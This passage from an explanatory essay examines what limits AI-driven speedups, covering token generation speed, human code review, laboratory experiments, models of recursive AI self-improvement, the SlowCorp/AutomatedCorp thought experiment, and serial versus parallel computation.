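| Actual gain in token speed | Share of time spent on tokens | Limit with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 times |
| 10 times | 91% | 11 times |
| 7 times | 96% | 24 times |
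| 5.6 times | 100% | none |

The lowest limit that fits the result is therefore 8.7. A log of how long the model spent generating tokens and how long it waited for tools would give a much better estimate.

Engineers can also make the tools faster. In the 100-minute example, waiting grows from 12 percent of the time at standard speed to 65 percent with Ultrafast. Halving the waiting would then save 5.8 minutes, almost exactly as much as generating tokens another 14 times faster.

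Er also reports a longer test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode took 11 hours and 11 minutes to answer them all, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Er describes the accuracy as comparable. But the models came from different companies, and Cerebras ran each in its own company's agent software, on different days. One model may also have written far more tokens per question, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of faster hardware.

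### When people have to check the work

In companies, the slow step is often getting a person to approve the machine's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave them twelve months to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for others to check before it is added to the main program.

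By April 2026 the average active developer at the company was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their preferred estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Some other methods gave lower estimates. The company did not assign the AI tools at random, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

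The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that automated reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 percent.

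Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the final decision than others of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers, who did not become faster. The share of changes it reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But that measure could miss code that is hard to maintain or faults that cause trouble much later.

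*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

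| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between the stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that must follow. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

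A simplified version with one stage shows how strong the limit is. If code and human effort both start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

With unlimited code and no extra effort, output rises to only 1.26 times its starting level. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which changes the exponents −3 and −1/3 to −1, and under it output would double. The first limit may be lower partly because extra code gives reviewers more work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job stays the same size.

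Bottlenecks may not explain all of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. A model may use many more lines than a person would to write the same function. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

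### Waiting for experiments

Researchers can't choose to skip the time cells take to grow, as a company can choose to skip a human review. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that thought alone can't reveal how to cure cancer or stop ageing, because researchers need experiments on living cells and bodies, which take time.

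Amodei treated the same problem as a matter of degree in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists study the marginal returns to labour, such as how much more a farm produces with one more worker on the same land. Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and listed five factors that could limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world:** Cells, animals and machines take a certain time to do things, however quickly a researcher thinks.
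- **The need for data:** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity:** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable forecaster can't predict them far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans:** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow the use of new ideas.
- **Physical laws:** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

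Amodei expected these factors to limit AI heavily at first, and less as it found ways around them. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expected the systems behind this tenfold speed-up to think 10 to 100 times as fast as people and to run in millions of copies.

Even a tenfold speed-up would require a large change in how biologists work. Suppose a study of mice takes one month to plan and analyse and six months to run. Instant thinking would shorten it from seven months to six, which is only 1.17 times faster. To make it ten times faster, researchers would also have to replace the six-month experiment with something that took three weeks.

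Laboratories and equipment are a further limit, because faster thinkers would still have to share them. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 percent of productivity growth to private research and development, and notes that much of this research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. About half of productivity growth comes from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings, which takes time to build.

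Experiments on AI itself can be much quicker than experiments on animals. OpenAI says researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, it expects them to run several rounds in one working day. That presumably applies only to experiments that consist mostly of running a language model, since faster token generation doesn't shorten the training of a new one.

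Training and testing new models also takes a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models it released. If a company's AI researchers had ideas a hundred times faster, it would still have the same number of chips to test them on.

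### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Some writers expect AI to overcome these limits through a feedback loop, in which AI systems find better methods for building AI, and the resulting systems find further improvements even faster. Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a loop would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. The condition is

**return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability > 1**

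Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. If the factors multiply to exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If their product is below 1, the growth rate falls over time unless people, chips or other inputs increase.

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. They estimate the effect of better methods on AI ability at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

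The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56.

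The calculation relies on staff estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their analysis also shows how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose building a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

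**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

If the two start out equal and AI makes *A*₂ unlimited, the overall efficiency only doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the amount of computing instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect the biggest gains where testing a new method takes little computing.

A strong self-improvement loop can still be slow if each gain in AI ability takes a long time to raise research productivity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models this delay separately from the size of the gain. If every new generation took three months to train, for example, there could be at most four generations a year, even if AI researchers made all their decisions instantly.

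Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* concludes that limited computing power and the months needed for training would both slow progress. Progress still accelerates in its model, because AI software improves faster than the effort needed for further improvements grows. The paper is about AI that could do all the work of AI development, whereas the estimate of 9 percent is for tools that people still direct.

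Thorstad doubts that automation would change the pattern, because good ideas become harder to find whether people or machines look for them. He cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Making researchers 18 times as productive over that period would only have offset the decline.

The disagreement depends largely on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2025 attempt to measure this in AI research was inconclusive. They suggest that companies ask their managers how much more progress the company would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

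### Getting around the slow step

A researcher who can't make experiments shorter may be able to run fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a mixture, and each test takes a day. Testing the ingredients one at a time would take about 500 days on average. Testing half of the remaining ingredients together each day would find the bad one in ten days.

A still better design takes one day. The researcher numbers the ingredients from 0 to 999 in binary, which needs ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests run at the same time, and the mixtures that spoil show which digits of the responsible ingredient's number are 1.

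The best design is 500 times as fast as the obvious one, even though each test still takes a day. A faster reasoner has more time to look for such designs before the next test has to start. But finding them also takes cleverness, and no design can finish in less than a day.

Simulation can remove even that day if researchers know a system's rules and a computer can apply them faster than events unfold. But it can't supply a missing fact about the world, so a simulated cell won't show the effect of a protein that its programmers knew nothing about.

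Researchers can also replace a slow step with a different one, as the software company did when it moved much of its code review to machines. This can save more time than speeding up the original step, but it may remove an important check.

How far such methods can go depends partly on how well people already run research. Newman doubts that human researchers are near any limit. He takes rare talents such as Einstein as a sign that further improvement is possible, though they don't show how much. He also describes an opposing view, for which he sees no evidence, that the universe is too complex for anyone to predict the results of experiments, so even a planet-sized AI in the year 2900 might have to proceed by trial and error, one laboratory experiment at a time.

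The AI researchers Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), tried to estimate the gain with a thought experiment about three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total computing power, but different amounts of time and staff:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
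| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each would get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of NormalCorp's year. If moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp helps at least as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, automation should make progress in AI methods at least ten times faster, and their best guess is 20 times.

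Anyone who expects much less from AutomatedCorp has to explain why losing time and people would hurt today's companies so much more than gaining them would help. One possible explanation is that human projects take time to get going. People may get almost nothing done in a week, so they can get far more done in a continuous year than in 50 separate weeks, but they may not get much more done in 50 continuous years than in 50 separate years.

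Another possibility is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the crop but having 100 times as much barely helps. They doubt that this matters much for AI research, because the computing power available for it grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in 12 years, with no obvious point at which more researchers stopped being useful. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* objected that the limit could be the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which did not grow in the same way.

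Greenblatt and Lifland reply to such doubts by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have less able researchers. The aliens could use the same arguments to conclude that a company like NormalCorp would gain little from its faster, more able researchers. Without specific evidence that returns fall off just above the human level, people have no more reason than the aliens to expect little gain from researchers faster and more able than their own.

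The argument helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but its result depends on a guess about SlowCorp. Even if the guess is right, progress does not speed up in proportion to thinking. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much researcher time as NormalCorp, and better researchers, yet Greenblatt and Lifland expect it to make progress only about 20 times as fast. Their factor of 50 for speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

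### Many copies or one fast reasoner

AI companies can add copies of a model far more easily than they can make each copy faster. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup from adding copies is limited by the share of the work that they can't divide among themselves. Suppose a task consists entirely of thinking, and 10 percent of it is a chain of steps that can't be divided. Sixty-four copies would finish the task 8.8 times as fast as one, and no number of copies could finish it more than ten times as fast. A single copy running 64 times as fast would speed up the chain too, so it would finish the whole task 64 times as fast.

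Some tasks that look like long chains of steps can be done in parallel. Adding a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 steps, but many helpers working at once can do it in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems have no such shortcut. Its example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at once, but in a hard one each square may depend on the ones filled in before it. Many easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

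Their formal definition uses networks of simple logic gates. A network's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each needs the result of the one before. A problem is parallel if a network can solve it with a manageable number of gates, growing at most as a power of the problem's size, and a depth that grows very slowly, at most as a power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is inherently serial.

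One example is Rule 110, a system that repeatedly updates a row of cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so eight short rules describe the whole system. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so predicting the thousandth row generally means working through the rows before it, however many processors are available.

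This conclusion rests on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about predicting the motion of many colliding bodies. An exact simulation that replaces a physical experiment may therefore need its own long chain of steps.

Language models face this limit too. A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out a chain of steps that grows with the size of the problem. Writing out a chain of thought adds more steps in sequence, so a model can solve problems that it can't solve in one pass. Running a thousand copies for one pass each does more work in total, but no copy completes more steps in sequence than it would alone.

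The theory concerns the hardest cases and exact answers. Many real instances of a serial problem may be easy to divide into parts that can be worked on at the same time, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Liu and colleagues hypothesize, but have not proved, that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial. Nobody has measured how much of a research project or a business strategy consists of thoughts that must follow one another.

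Where copies can divide the work, they still have to coordinate. Greenblatt and Lifland use a common approximation in which the output of *N* workers grows as

**output ∝ Nᵃ**

with *a* below 1, because larger teams duplicate work and spend more time keeping one another informed. They assume an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.3, a workforce 50 times as large produces only 3.2 times as much. Matching the effect of making every worker ten times as fast would take about 2,150 times as many workers.

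AI copies might coordinate better than people, because they can share their working notes in full and start with the same knowledge. But when agents translated Bun, some of them undid one another's work at first.

Extra computing can also make up for lower ability, though how much is needed is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 16 to 35 percent more computing for running AI researchers. Making up the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then take 11 to 120 times as much computing. These figures combine two older studies of different tasks, and the weaker model probably could not do some of the stronger model's work, however many copies were run.

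Copies of the same model may also think too much alike. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI researchers that each match the best human could still do worse as a group, because they would miss ideas a more varied team would find. Their estimate for AutomatedCorp assumes its developers have already solved this problem.
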